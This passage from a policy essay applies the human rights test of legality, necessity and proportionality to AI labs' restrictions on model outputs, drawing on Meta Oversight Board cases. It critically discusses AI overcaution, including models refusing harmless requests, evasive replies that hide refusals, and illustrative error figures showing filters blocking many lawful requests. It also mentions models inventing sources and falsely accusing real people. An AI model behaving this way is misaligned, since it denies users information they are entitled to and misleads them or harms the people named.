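A legitimate aim is only one part of the three-part test. The mayor in MAYOR has a right to protection from a false accusation of bribery, but a lab could provide it by correcting one sentence or by refusing every question that names the mayor. The requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality help the lab choose between such responses.

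The UN Human Rights Committee set out the test for governments, so a lab would have to adapt it. Douek (2021) adapts it for social media platforms in the law review article *Governing Online Speech*. In her version, a platform should publish its restrictions in advance, explain their purpose and name the interests it has weighed. It should also show that each restriction serves its purpose, goes no further than necessary and is proportionate to the importance of the aim. A lab could adopt this version almost unchanged, but parts of it are harder to apply to a model's outputs than to posts.

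### Whether a user could foresee the refusal

A law that restricts speech has to be public and precise. The Committee adds that it must guide the officials who enforce it and not give them "unfettered discretion". The equivalent test for a lab is whether a user who had read its published rules could have foreseen the refusal. If the rules banned "content that damages reputations", a user who wanted evidence about a ministry couldn't tell whether the ban applied. The user could predict refusals much more easily if the rules banned "accusing a real person of a crime without a reliable source".

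Publishing a precise rule isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. A model trained on examples of requests to refuse may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them, and small differences in wording can affect whether it refuses. A lab could test whether its rules predict the model's behavior by showing the rules and several hundred requests to people who haven't seen the model's answers, and asking them which requests it will refuse. Frequent wrong predictions would mean that the rules are too vague or that the model doesn't follow them.

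Vague rules can also come from governments. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, applies the three-part test to state measures on AI in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. The brief warns that vague prohibitions lead companies to censor too much for fear of breaking the law. It adds that legality is harder to demonstrate for informal measures. If a ministry phones a lab and asks it to "be careful" with budget questions, users have no text to read or challenge.

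Evasive replies do worst on legality, because the user can't recognise them as refusals. The Committee expects public authorities to give reasons when they refuse a request for information, and to arrange appeals. A lab isn't a public authority, but a one-line reason would still let the user rephrase the request, complain or look elsewhere. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) similarly proposes that people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of how a system works. The note, which was put before member governments in April 2026, advises states on applying Article 10 of the European Convention and acknowledges that the Strasbourg court has not yet ruled on generative AI.

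### The link between the text and the harm

A restriction also has to serve the purpose the lab gave for it. If a lab's published reason for limiting political flyers is to prevent violence, the lab can't use the same rule to stay on good terms with a government.

To show that a restriction is necessary, the Committee says, a state must identify the precise threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The Committee cites its 2004 decision on Shin Hak-chul, a South Korean artist. South Korean courts had convicted Shin and confiscated his painting of rice planting because they considered it helpful to North Korea. The Committee found a violation because the government had not explained what threat the painting posed or why punishing him was necessary.

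One way to judge whether a connection is direct is to count the human decisions between the text and the harm. A flyer against a king could contribute to unrest, but only if many readers accept its message and decide to riot. A message that tells an angry crowd outside an embassy to set fire to the building is much closer to the harm, like the speech outside the corn dealer's house in Mill's example. The connection in MAYOR is even more direct, because the mayor's reputation suffers as soon as a reader believes the false claim about a conviction.

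Instructions for making a pathogen are harder to fit into this standard. The user would need materials, skill and perhaps months of work, so the threat isn't imminent. But the Committee's wording comes from cases about speech that works by persuasion. Others can answer a persuasive text, and the police can often intervene before anyone acts on it. A working recipe gives a determined person the ability to cause harm, and arguing against it doesn't remove that ability. The lab may also have no later chance to prevent its use. It therefore seems reasonable to require that the connection be direct but not that the harm be imminent, although this goes somewhat beyond the Committee's own examples.

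A restriction is unnecessary if the same protection is available without limiting expression. The Committee found that Quebec could have protected French without banning commercial advertising in English, for instance by requiring signs to use both languages. The Committee also assesses necessity itself and gives governments no "margin of appreciation", meaning room to decide for themselves. A lab could likewise assess complaints itself, treating the ministry's claim that a summary is dangerous as a reason to investigate but not as evidence of danger.

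### Less restrictive options

A proportionate restriction must be suitable for protecting the interest and be the "least intrusive instrument" among those that might protect it. Its burden on expression must also be in proportion to the interest at stake. A lab has at least seven options, listed here roughly from mildest to harshest.

1. Sourcing: the model links each claim about an official to a court record, audit or news report that the user can check.
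2. Caveat: the model answers in full and explains what is uncertain, for example that the ministry disputes one of the figures.
3. Correction: the lab replaces a false statement with a true one, or with an admission that the model found no evidence.
4. Notice: the model leaves out a specific detail, such as an informant's name, and tells the user what it omitted and why.
5. Block in one country: users in that country can't get the text, but users everywhere else can.
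6. Narrow refusal: the model declines one kind of request everywhere, such as inventing criminal convictions for real people, and answers other questions about them.
7. Blanket refusal: the model declines every request about a person, institution or subject.

The order is approximate. For example, blocking all political questions in a populous country would burden users more than refusing worldwide to invent convictions. Telling the user is also useful alongside any of the harsher options.

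The least intrusive option still has to be effective against the harm. Adding a caveat to a recipe for a pathogen leaves the recipe intact, so it isn't an alternative to refusing. Having models cite their sources can also fail. The Council of Europe notes that models cite sources that don't exist, and that even systems connected to a search engine often attribute claims to the wrong source. If a model credits a false story to a respected newspaper, readers may find it more believable than the same story with no source.

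A less obvious weakness of caveats is that if a model added them to only some of its answers about officials, users could become more likely to believe the others, assuming that someone had checked them. Douek cites research by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues on this "implied truth effect". They found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

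The Committee accepts a ban on a whole publication only if the unlawful content can't be separated from the rest, and it expects restrictions on websites to target specific content. By the same reasoning, a lab shouldn't withhold a whole answer if removing one sentence would prevent the harm, or block a whole subject if withholding one answer would. A blanket refusal would be justified only if almost any answer on the subject could cause serious harm, which is hard to imagine when the subject is a mayor or a ministry.

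Douek points out that social media platforms can choose from more measures than governments traditionally could. They can label a post, recommend it to fewer people, stop its author from earning money from it or make it harder to share. Most of these have no equivalent for a private answer from a chatbot, since nobody is sharing it yet. But a lab can change the text before anyone reads it, which a platform can't normally do to a user's post. This makes correction much easier, but it also makes hidden censorship easier because the user never sees the original.

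### How an output differs from a post

A platform removes a post after someone has published it, but a model refuses before anything is published. Lawyers call a measure that stops expression before publication a prior restraint, and courts tend to be especially suspicious of it because nobody can judge the harm of a text that never appeared. Douek compares automated filters that check posts at upload to prior restraints, and a filter on a model's output acts even earlier. In other respects a refusal is milder than a removal, because the user doesn't lose an account or an audience and can write the text by hand or try another model.

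An unpublished output also has only one reader at first. The Council of Europe uses the phrase "audience of one" for information that a system tailors to a single user. A false accusation that one person reads in private does less damage than one on the front page. But the model may repeat it to thousands of users separately, without the mayor or any journalist seeing it happen. Some products also post a model's text directly to social media, before anyone can check it.

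A lab's rule can apply to every user at once, including users of other companies' products built on the model. The Global Network Initiative warns that state measures aimed at AI development can have broad effects for this reason. A lab therefore can't easily justify its restrictions case by case. Douek accepts that nobody can apply a full proportionality test to each of millions of posts. She leaves open whether to apply it to broad categories of speech, to subcategories or to particular countries. It makes sense for labs to test each rule against the narrowest type of request that the model can reliably recognise. "Requests about officials" is too broad because it includes schoolchildren's homework as well as smear campaigns.

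The lab usually doesn't know what the user intends to do with the text. A novelist, a fact-checker and a blackmailer might all ask for a convincing news story about a mayor taking bribes. A platform can look at where someone posted the story, whether they presented it as fiction and how readers reacted, but a lab has only the request, perhaps the earlier conversation, and whatever the user has chosen to disclose.

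Finally, the model can be the source of a falsehood. A lab that corrects a criminal conviction its model invented silences nobody, unlike a platform that removes a lie, which usually silences the person who wrote it. The Council of Europe suggests several criteria for deciding whether AI-assisted text deserves the same protection as human expression, including whether a person directed it and how far the output departs from what the user intended. Under these criteria, the text in FLYER would get much stronger protection than the false sentence in MAYOR.

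### The Rabat factors when a model writes the text

Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Governments have often used vague versions of this prohibition against the minorities it should protect. To help courts apply the prohibition more carefully, the UN's human rights office published the Rabat Plan of Action (OHCHR, 2012), an agreement among experts that proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime.

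| Factor | What a court examines | What a lab can assess when the model writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation when someone made and spread the statement | Partly: the lab may know about recent violence in the user's country, but not where the text will appear |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Rarely: most users are unknown, though a lab may know its business customers |
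| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | Rarely: some users state their purpose, but they may be lying |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the text is, its style and its arguments | Mostly: the lab has both the request and the full text |
| Extent | The size of the audience, the means of distribution and how often the message appears | Partly: the lab knows how many users get similar text and whether the product publishes it automatically |
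| Likelihood and imminence | Whether the speech has a reasonable probability of causing action against the group | Rarely: the lab can't see the audience, though a request may mention a time, place or crowd |

*One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a UN summary of the plan, says speech should be a crime only if it meets all six parts of the test. That threshold is suitable for a prison sentence but would be too high for a model's refusal, which punishes nobody. If a lab had to prove the user's intent before its model could refuse, the model would have to write almost any incitement on request. The six factors are more useful to labs as questions to consider than as conditions that must all be met.

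Suppose a user asks for a speech that blames a religious minority for high rents. The lab can see that the text would be hostile but wouldn't call for violence. It doesn't know whether the user is a student preparing for a debate or a militia leader with a radio station. If the user instead asks for a speech urging listeners to burn down the minority's homes tonight, the content provides evidence of intent, likelihood and imminence, so the lab can refuse without knowing who the user is.

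The speech about rents is the harder request. The Rabat Plan distinguishes three kinds of speech: criminal speech, speech that might justify a civil lawsuit or an administrative penalty, and speech that justifies no sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. If the speech about rents falls in the third category, its hostility alone doesn't make refusal necessary. The model could write about the rent dispute, challenge the claim that the minority is to blame, and decline to invent statistics against the minority. In a town where attacks on the minority had begun that week, the context would support a stricter response.

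A lab can sometimes judge a series of requests rather than a single one. If the same account asks for dozens of hostile speeches, then for the addresses of the minority's places of worship, the lab has much better evidence of intent than it had at first. Restricting that account would affect one user, whereas a stricter general rule would affect everyone who asks about the minority. But to detect such patterns, the lab has to monitor conversations, which reduces users' privacy.

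Content and form are also harder to assess in practice than in principle. The Council of Europe warns that automated safeguards are especially likely to harm free expression when they lack human oversight and miss the context of parody, satire or art. A filter might treat a comic monologue by a fictional bigot as sincere bigotry because many of the words are the same.

### Choosing which errors to make

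Since a lab can't examine every request, its rules will sometimes block lawful text and sometimes let harmful text through. Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests naming public officials, and 2,000 of these seek unlawful defamation. A filter that stops 90% of the 2,000 but wrongly blocks 5% of the others would let 200 requests for defamation through and wrongly block 49,900 other requests.

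| Type of request (invented figures) | Total | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks unlawful defamation | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Lawful | 998,000 | 49,900 | 948,100 |

The filter blocks about 28 lawful requests for every request for defamation it stops, mainly because lawful requests outnumber unlawful ones by 499 to 1. At that ratio, even a small error rate among lawful requests produces many wrongful blocks.

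The lab could make the filter more lenient. Suppose a lenient setting stops 60% of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful ones. It would stop 1,200 unlawful requests and block 4,990 lawful ones, or about four lawful requests blocked for each unlawful one stopped. Switching to the strict setting would stop 600 more unlawful requests and block 44,910 more lawful ones, or about 75 for each additional unlawful request stopped. That figure is more useful for choosing between the two settings than the strict setting's average of 28.

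Douek argues that content moderation at scale always involves choices of this kind. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts, so even a very accurate system would have made many mistakes. For a given level of technology, a platform can usually miss fewer harmful posts only by removing more harmless ones. Douek therefore rejects what she calls "posts-as-trumps", which focuses on the speech interest in each post. She argues that platforms should instead decide which errors they prefer, publish their error rates and defend them. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* responds critically to a later article in which she criticised the attention other scholars gave to individual high-profile decisions.

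Accepting that errors are inevitable doesn't determine which ones to prefer. Let *H* be the average harm that the filter prevents by stopping an unlawful request, and *C* the average cost of blocking a lawful one. The strict filter does more good than harm, compared with having no filter, only if

1,800 × *H* > 49,900 × *C*

so *H* has to be about 28 times as large as *C*. For defamation of officials, this is hard to show. Someone who wants to spread a lie about a mayor can write it without a model, so stopping the request may prevent little harm. Many blocked users can also write their own text, which reduces *C*, but those who wanted information can't supply it themselves. Some of them will be voters checking a candidate's record, and the Covenant gives particular value to free debate about politics.

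The result changes when the harm is grave. Suppose the same filter screened 1,000,000 biology requests, and 2,000 of them sought help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Blocking 28 lawful requests for each of these it stopped would clearly be worthwhile. It might be worthwhile even if only one request in the million came from a would-be attacker. The filter would then block almost 50,000 lawful requests for a 90% chance of stopping that one, but most of the students and researchers affected would only lose some time, while the attack could kill thousands. The lab would still need to look for a less restrictive option, such as a narrower filter or separate access for verified researchers.

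Platforms made a similar choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They sent human moderators home and relied more on automated systems, expecting to remove more legitimate posts by mistake. They accepted this because they thought health misinformation was unusually dangerous. But Douek also describes a case where the aim was serious and the filter worked poorly. In March 2020 Facebook tried to prevent profiteering by banning advertisements for medical masks. Its automated systems then obstructed volunteers sewing masks for medical workers, while scammers' advertisements continued to appear.

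One philosophical objection to the formula is that *H* and *C* have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared balancing such interests to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The objection is fair if anyone treats 28 as a precise threshold. But a lab that installs the filter has already decided that preventing the harm justifies blocking the lawful requests. Making that judgment explicit lets other people criticise it, as Douek argues about balancing in general.

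The conclusion also depends on the invented error rates. Current language models interpret context much better than the moderation systems Douek described in 2021, so a rate of 5% may be too high. At 0.1%, the filter would block 998 lawful requests, fewer than the 1,800 unlawful ones it would stop. But such improvements have a limit, because whether an accusation is defamatory depends partly on whether it is true, which often can't be determined from the wording of a request.

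A lab therefore has to measure both kinds of error. The Council of Europe recommends assessing safeguards before introducing them, in case they restrict expression more than their designers intended. A lab could run a new filter on a sample of requests without blocking anything, then ask reviewers to check both the requests it flagged and some that it didn't. The note also finds a considerable gap in monitoring undue restrictions on expression, even though AI incident trackers and risk taxonomies exist. If a lab counted only the 200 defamatory outputs that its filter missed, tightening the filter would always look like an improvement, however many lawful requests it blocked.

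### The three requests

A lab that refused FLYER would have trouble meeting the legality requirement, because a rule that users must "follow applicable law" wouldn't warn a user in Australia, where the king's insult law doesn't apply, that the request would be refused. The refusal also lacks a legitimate aim, which is enough reason for the model to write the flyer. Necessity would also be hard to show, because ordinary criticism of a distant king has no direct connection to any violence.

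The result would be different for parts of a flyer that went beyond criticism. If the user asked to include an invented accusation of murder, the model could leave it out, explain why and write the rest. If the flyer told people to attack the king's embassy that evening, the lab could have the model refuse to write the call to violence. Neither exception would justify a general refusal to write flyers about kings.

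In MAYOR, a rule against inventing criminal accusations against real people is precise and foreseeable, and it serves a legitimate aim. It is directly connected to the harm, because readers who believe the false conviction will think less of the mayor. The lab should therefore stop the model from repeating the false claim. A general warning that AI can make mistakes isn't enough, since it leaves the accusation in place.

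Correction is the least intrusive option that could work. The model could reply that it found no record of a conviction, and the lab could require a reliable source before the model reports that any named person has been convicted. The source requirement would withhold some true answers for which the model couldn't find a source, but it would protect many people besides the mayor. If the model kept repeating the false claim, the lab could temporarily refuse questions about the mayor's criminal record and tell users why. Blocking the mayor's name would be disproportionate because it would also block true answers.

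In MINISTRY, the ministry wants the lab to restrict an accurate summary of published evidence. Protecting the ministry from a loss of public trust isn't a legitimate aim, so the restriction fails whether the model refuses or gives a vaguer answer. A vaguer answer would also fail on legality. The lab doesn't need to estimate how much trust the ministry might lose, or look for a milder way to protect that trust.

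The model should give the summary and link to the evidence. It should also include any relevant reply the ministry has published, because that helps the user judge the accusation. If the evidence contains a junior employee's home address, the model can omit the address and say so, since the employee has a right to privacy and the user doesn't need the address to understand how the ministry spent its budget.

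## How the standard has worked in social media moderation

Most experience of applying the three-part test inside a company comes from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Since January 2021, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, has used the test to judge whether the company should have removed particular posts. Several of the Board's cases involve presidents and prime ministers, which makes these cases useful for judging complaints like the king's in FLYER.

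### From a UN report to a company's own board

David Kaye, an American law professor, argued for this use of the test as the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), he asked social media companies to build human rights principles into their terms of service, so that removing a post would have to meet the same requirements as a state restriction on speech.

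Kaye thought the alternatives were worse. The companies' own rules depended on their business models and on vague claims about what their "community" needed, while national laws were unsuitable for platforms with users all over the world. He accepted that the UN Guiding Principles don't bind companies, but thought the platforms' huge role in public life was a strong reason to follow them. He also made the tactical argument that a company that applies human rights standards to its own rules is in a better position to demand that governments respect them. A company that bans "offensive" posts to please advertisers, for example, would struggle to object when a government tells it to remove a post for being offensive.

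Kaye worried that governments could get posts removed without going to court. When an official makes a legal demand, a platform generally blocks the post only in that official's country. But the official can instead report the post for breaking the platform's own rules. If the platform agrees, it generally removes the post worldwide, and no judge considers whether the removal was justified. Kaye wanted companies to apply the same legal checks to both kinds of request, insist on written requests from a valid authority, and publish figures on both.

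Kaye also supported an independent "social media council" that could hear complaints from across the industry and help develop a kind of case law. Facebook, as Meta was then called, set up a board for its own platforms instead. Users can appeal to the board if Meta removes their post or leaves up a post they reported, and Meta can also refer cases. A five-member panel prepares each decision, and a majority of the board approves it. Meta must follow the decision about the post and consider applying it to identical posts in similar contexts. It must also respond to the board's recommendations about its general rules, but it doesn't have to follow them.

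When the Board applies the test, it treats Meta's rules as if they were the law that Article 19 requires. Its authority to do this comes from Meta's promises rather than the Covenant. Meta committed to the Guiding Principles in a human rights policy it announced in 2021, and it could withdraw that policy.

### Insults and slogans aimed at leaders

In May 2021 a regional news outlet in Colombia shared a 22-second video of a march against President Iván Duque's government. The marchers chanted about his tax reform, and in one line they used a word that Facebook lists as an anti-gay slur. Facebook removed the post as hate speech and rejected the outlet's appeal.

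In the Oversight Board's *Colombia protests*, the claimants were gay people rather than the president. The Board agreed that the slur broke Facebook's rule, that even casual use of it could harm gay men, and that protecting people from discrimination was a legitimate aim. But it found the removal disproportionate because the slur appeared once, in a chant that was mainly about the president, during historically important protests. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post under its "newsworthiness allowance", which lets the company keep a post that breaks a rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. It also criticised the rule on legality grounds because Facebook kept its list of slurs secret.

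The next case concerned a possible threat. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon in which the beard of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, formed a fist around a chained woman in a hijab. The caption included the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei", though Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with Khamenei". A moderator removed the post as a threat. Meta then barred the user from posting for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30. Its software closed the user's appeal without review.

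Meta restored the post as newsworthy after the Board took the case. By then the penalties had ended and the government's "National Day of Hijab and Chastity" had passed. The user had posted only days before that day, which was an occasion for protests.

In the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), the first problem was legality. Meta's confidential guidance allowed "death to" statements about most people but required moderators to remove them if the target was a "high-risk person". That category included heads of state, so rulers had an extra protection that users couldn't know about. The Board accepted that protecting Khamenei's life was a legitimate aim, but found that the removal did nothing to achieve it because readers wouldn't take the slogan as a call to kill him. It said that "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be much more dangerous, because a religious decree calls for the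 novelist's death and an attacker had recently tried to kill him.

Meta replied that moderators who handle posts in bulk need "bright-line" rules, even if these sometimes catch harmless speech. The Board wasn't persuaded, partly because Meta had made three temporary exceptions for this slogan, during earlier protests and an election. Meta made none for the 2022 protests, although that September it let Iranians write "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Board considered a more direct threat than the slogan.

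The same problem came up in Japan in January 2024. A Threads user replied to a post about Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and a scandal over his party's unreported funds. The reply called for an explanation in parliament and added hashtags telling the "tax evasion glasses" to drop dead. It received no likes. Three weeks later a moderator removed it as a threat, and a second moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the reply after the Board selected the case.

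The Oversight Board took the risk of violence seriously in *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister*. An assassin had killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, and a man had attacked one of Kishida's campaign events with a pipe bomb in 2023. But language experts told the Board that Japanese speakers mostly use the phrase to express dislike, and other experts found no clear link between online threats and the recent attacks. Someone who wants a politician to answer to parliament is also unlikely to be asking for his death. The Board concluded that removing the reply wasn't the least intrusive way to keep Kishida safe.

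Both moderators spoke Japanese and knew Japan's politics, so their mistake is hard to blame on ignorance. The Board blamed Meta's instructions, which told moderators to look for a threatening phrase and a target but did not let them judge whether the threat was credible. It considered reserving these decisions for Meta's specialists, but rejected the idea because Meta has too few specialists and more real death threats would have stayed online.

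The Board did not treat a leader's loss of esteem as a reason for removal in any of these cases. For Khamenei and Kishida, only a threat to their physical safety could justify removal, and in the Colombian case the harm that counted was harm to gay people. By this reasoning, a king could object to a flyer that credibly threatened him but not to one that mocked him.

### A leader who threatened his opponents

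In January 2023 Hun Sen, who had ruled Cambodia since 1985, streamed a speech live on his official Facebook page. Opponents had accused his party of stealing votes. He told them to choose between the legal system and "a bat", and spoke of sending gangsters to their homes. The video received about 600,000 views.

Two moderators found no violation. Meta's policy experts disagreed but left the video up as newsworthy, partly because local media hadn't reported the threats and Cambodians had an interest in knowing about them.

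The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023) rejects this argument. Hun Sen's government had shut down most of the independent press, so Meta's approach would reward a ruler for silencing journalists. Even if Meta removed the threats from his page, other people could still post reports of them. The Board found that removal served his opponents' rights to life, physical security and political participation. Removal was necessary because his control of the police, the army and the courts made the threats credible. Human Rights Watch had already linked several attacks on opposition members to the speech. Politicians in high office must normally tolerate more criticism, but Hun Sen's position also made his own words more dangerous.

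Meta removed the video, as it was obliged to, but rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. It explained in *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) that it had designed such suspensions for short crises. Where repression has no end date, it argued, a suspension could become indefinite and cut people off from information about their leaders. Meta supported this by quoting the Board's own earlier decisions about the value of social media in repressive countries.

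Hun Sen had meanwhile closed his account and suggested that he might block Facebook in Cambodia, VOA Khmer reported, and his government had banned the Board's members from the country. After Meta refused to suspend his account, the government let Facebook keep operating, according to Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*. Meta didn't mention the possible block among its reasons. Still, a company that could lose a whole country's users has an obvious motive not to anger that country's ruler, and adopting the three-part test doesn't remove it.

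### Requests from police and governments

The Board has also tried to find out when governments are behind a removal. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), and invited people to discuss his solitary confinement in a Turkish prison. The PKK is an armed group that Turkey and the United States list as terrorist. Meta removed the post on the grounds that it supported a dangerous person.

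The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Öcalan's isolation*. While the Board was considering the case, Meta discovered that it had written guidance in 2017 allowing such discussion, but had lost track of the guidance for three years after changing its review system. The error did not require pressure from Turkey, but users could not have known that. The Board therefore recommended that Meta tell users when a removal follows a government request. It also asked for separate figures for requests based on national law and those based on Meta's own rules, the two routes Kaye had described.

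In the Board's Shared Al Jazeera Post case, a user in Egypt had shared a May 2021 news report about a threat by the armed wing of Hamas, adding only the word "Ooh". Facebook removed the post but restored it after the Board took the case, and the Board agreed with that decision. The Board also asked Facebook whether Israel had requested removals during that month's fighting. Facebook replied that it had received no valid legal request about this post and declined to answer the rest of the question, which left open whether Israel had made informal requests.

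The Board recommended a transparent process for all government requests, and an independent review of how Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out that review and reported in 2022 that Facebook had removed too much Arabic content and that this had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression.

In the UK Drill Music case, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta in January 2022 to review every post containing "Secrets Not Safe", a song by the rapper Chinx (OS), because they feared gang retaliation. Meta found a veiled threat in the lyrics and removed a clip under its own rules on violence, so no court was involved. The Oversight Board overturned the removal because Meta didn't have enough evidence of a credible threat.

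The Oversight Board sent the police a freedom of information request to find out how often they made such requests. According to the force's corrected figures, it made 992 requests about drill music to social media and streaming companies in one year, and 879 of them led to removals. This method relies on freedom of information law, which applies to the police but not to Meta, so it would not work in a country without such a law.

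These cases led to some practical changes. The Oversight Board reports that in 2024 Meta began telling users the specific reason for a removal, including whether a government had requested it. Meta also publishes some information about the requests it receives. The user in the drill case could not appeal to the Board because Meta's internal specialists had made the decision. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes how the company later expanded appeals. The public still depends on Meta, however, for an account of informal government pressure.

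### How much Meta has changed

The Oversight Board hears very few of the cases that users send it. In the period covered by its *Annual Report 2021*, it received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, fewer than one for every 50,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in 14 of the 20, but it deliberately chooses difficult and important cases, so this isn't an estimate of Meta's general error rate. The Board selected a larger share of the company's own referrals. By March 2021, it had selected three of the 26 cases Facebook had referred (Facebook 2021).

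The Board can help people who never appealed if Meta applies a decision to similar posts. After the Iran case, Meta accepted that the slogan was political speech in the context of the protests, as its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* records, and agreed to tell moderators to allow it. The Board later counted posts containing the slogan. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) reports about 30% more of them on Instagram than before the decision and no statistically significant difference on Facebook. The Instagram figure is encouraging but weak evidence, because the number of posts also depends on how many people are protesting.

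In December 2025 the Board reported that Meta had implemented about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations, but these vary greatly in importance. After the Hun Sen decision, Meta rejected two of the six recommendations, was still assessing two and agreed to implement two in part. In one of these last two, the Board had asked Meta to publish its reasons whenever it acts against a head of state's account. Meta answered that it may do so "on a case-by-case basis" and classed this as partial implementation.

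The Board made three recommendations in the Japanese case. In *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024), Meta accepted only one in full, to add a link to an existing definition of public figures. It was still reconsidering its "death to" rule at the time, 22 months after the Board first criticised it.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced much larger changes. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on hateful speech about immigration and gender, and limited automated enforcement mainly to serious violations. It hadn't asked the Board for a formal opinion first. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing a prior assessment of the effects on human rights. Some of the changes were arguably in line with the Board's decisions, since the Board had complained for years that Meta removed too much political speech. But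 the Guiding Principles require a company to examine whom its policies might hurt, and a change that helps protesters in Iran could expose migrants elsewhere to more abuse.

That November, Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out if it extended Community Notes, the user-written corrections that had replaced fact-checking, beyond the United States. The answer would affect users, but Meta had already made the main decision. The company has obeyed the Board's rulings on individual posts, so the standard constrains those decisions to some extent. It constrains the general rules much less, although they affect far more people.

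### Whether the test is too vague to decide cases

Douek supports proportionality as a method for platforms, but in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) she argues that human rights law is too indeterminate to give clear answers in hard cases. Two people can honestly apply the same requirements to the same post and disagree. International bodies have also said little about moderating millions of posts a day. A company could therefore choose the answer it prefers and claim that human rights law requires it.

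The dispute over Hun Sen's accounts supports this objection. The Board relied on Cambodians' rights to life and political participation, while Meta relied on their access to information. Both could cite the same standard, which doesn't specify how much weight each right should have.

But the test can rule out bad reasons even though it leaves hard cases open. A ministry's complaint about an accurate summary fails at the legitimate aim stage, before any weighing begins. The test also makes a company explain itself. In the Iran case, the Board put 29 written questions to Meta, and the public learned that heads of state were on a secret list. Douek doesn't propose abandoning human rights law, and sees some value in it as a common language for arguing with companies.

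The objection is in one respect stronger when a company generates the text. The Board had months to study a single cartoon, with help from linguists and regional experts, while a model has to respond within seconds to a request whose purpose may be unclear. If the lab trains the model to refuse only when refusal is "proportionate", its training determines what that word means in millions of conversations, and nobody writes a decision explaining the result.

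In another respect, generated text makes the problem easier. Facebook could leave the Colombian video up or take it down, but it couldn't remove one word from the marchers' chant. A model asked for a protest chant can write one without the slur. Some of the Board's hardest choices arose because every option sacrificed something important, and a lab that can change the wording will face fewer such choices.

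### Whether a company can have public aims

Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group on speech that can inspire violence, raised a different problem in *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020). Article 19 allows restrictions that protect national security, but a company has no national security to protect. Benesch favours using human rights law to govern platforms, though she argues that someone first has to work out which of its provisions make sense for a company.

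The Board's cases about leaders suggest a partial answer, since in all of them it could rely on the rights of particular people, such as Hun Sen's opponents. The same approach works for many public aims, because revealing where troops will be tomorrow endangers the soldiers' lives, and false medical advice endangers patients. If a government cites national security but can't explain whose rights are at risk, a company has little basis for acting on the claim.

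A lab can press the objection further than a platform can, because its model writes the text rather than carrying other people's words. A ghostwriter isn't expected to show a legitimate aim before turning down a commission, and a lab might claim the same freedom. The comparison has some merit when a user asks for the model's own opinion, such as which party to vote for. It is less convincing when the user wants help with a flyer to hand out as their own. A lab's rule can also affect everyone who uses a product built on its model, whereas a ghostwriter's refusal affects one client.

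The objection is much weaker in MAYOR, because a company doesn't need a public aim to correct a false accusation that its own product generated.

### Who gets to decide

In *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (2023), the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin argues that relying on human rights law gives experts in that law too much power. Decisions about what people may say are political, and reasonable people disagree about them. If the law doesn't dictate the answers, the lawyers and advocacy groups who interpret it are making political choices that look technical, and ordinary users have little influence over those choices.

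The Board invites public comments, but few people send them. It received 18 on the Colombian video, seven of them from Latin America and the Caribbean. It received 162 on the Iranian case, including 65 from the United States and Canada and 36 from the Middle East and North Africa. Some of the North American comments may have come from Iranians abroad, and Iran blocks Facebook, so these numbers don't prove that the Board ignored the people affected. Advice on reforming the Board also tends to come from specialists. Lanza and Jackson (2021), for example, passed on the concerns of civil society groups in the Americas and proposed ways to make better use of human rights standards. Edison Lanza had been a special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and Matías Jackson teaches technology law.

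More direct participation has its own problems. Facebook used to let users vote on policy changes, but fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users took part in the last vote, in 2012. Majorities are also poor judges of speech by unpopular minorities, which is one reason for having rights. Experts who publish their reasons are easier to challenge than an anonymous policy team, which is the most likely alternative inside a company.

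Dvoskin's objection strengthens more than the other two when the company generates the text. The Colombian video existed before Facebook removed it, so outsiders could watch it and argue about the decision. When a model refuses a request, usually only the user sees the refusal, and even the user may not notice an evasive reply. In 2026 the Board had to send models its own requests to study what they refuse. Labs could make outside criticism easier by asking for public comments on a rule before training a model to follow it, and by publishing samples of refused requests, with users' consent and without identifying details.

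## False statements about real people and companies

MAYOR closely resembles a real case. In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Hood was actually the whistleblower. He never went to court, but other people and companies did. By July 2026, *Large Libel Models*, Reason's series of posts on American libel cases over AI output, had counted nine suits.

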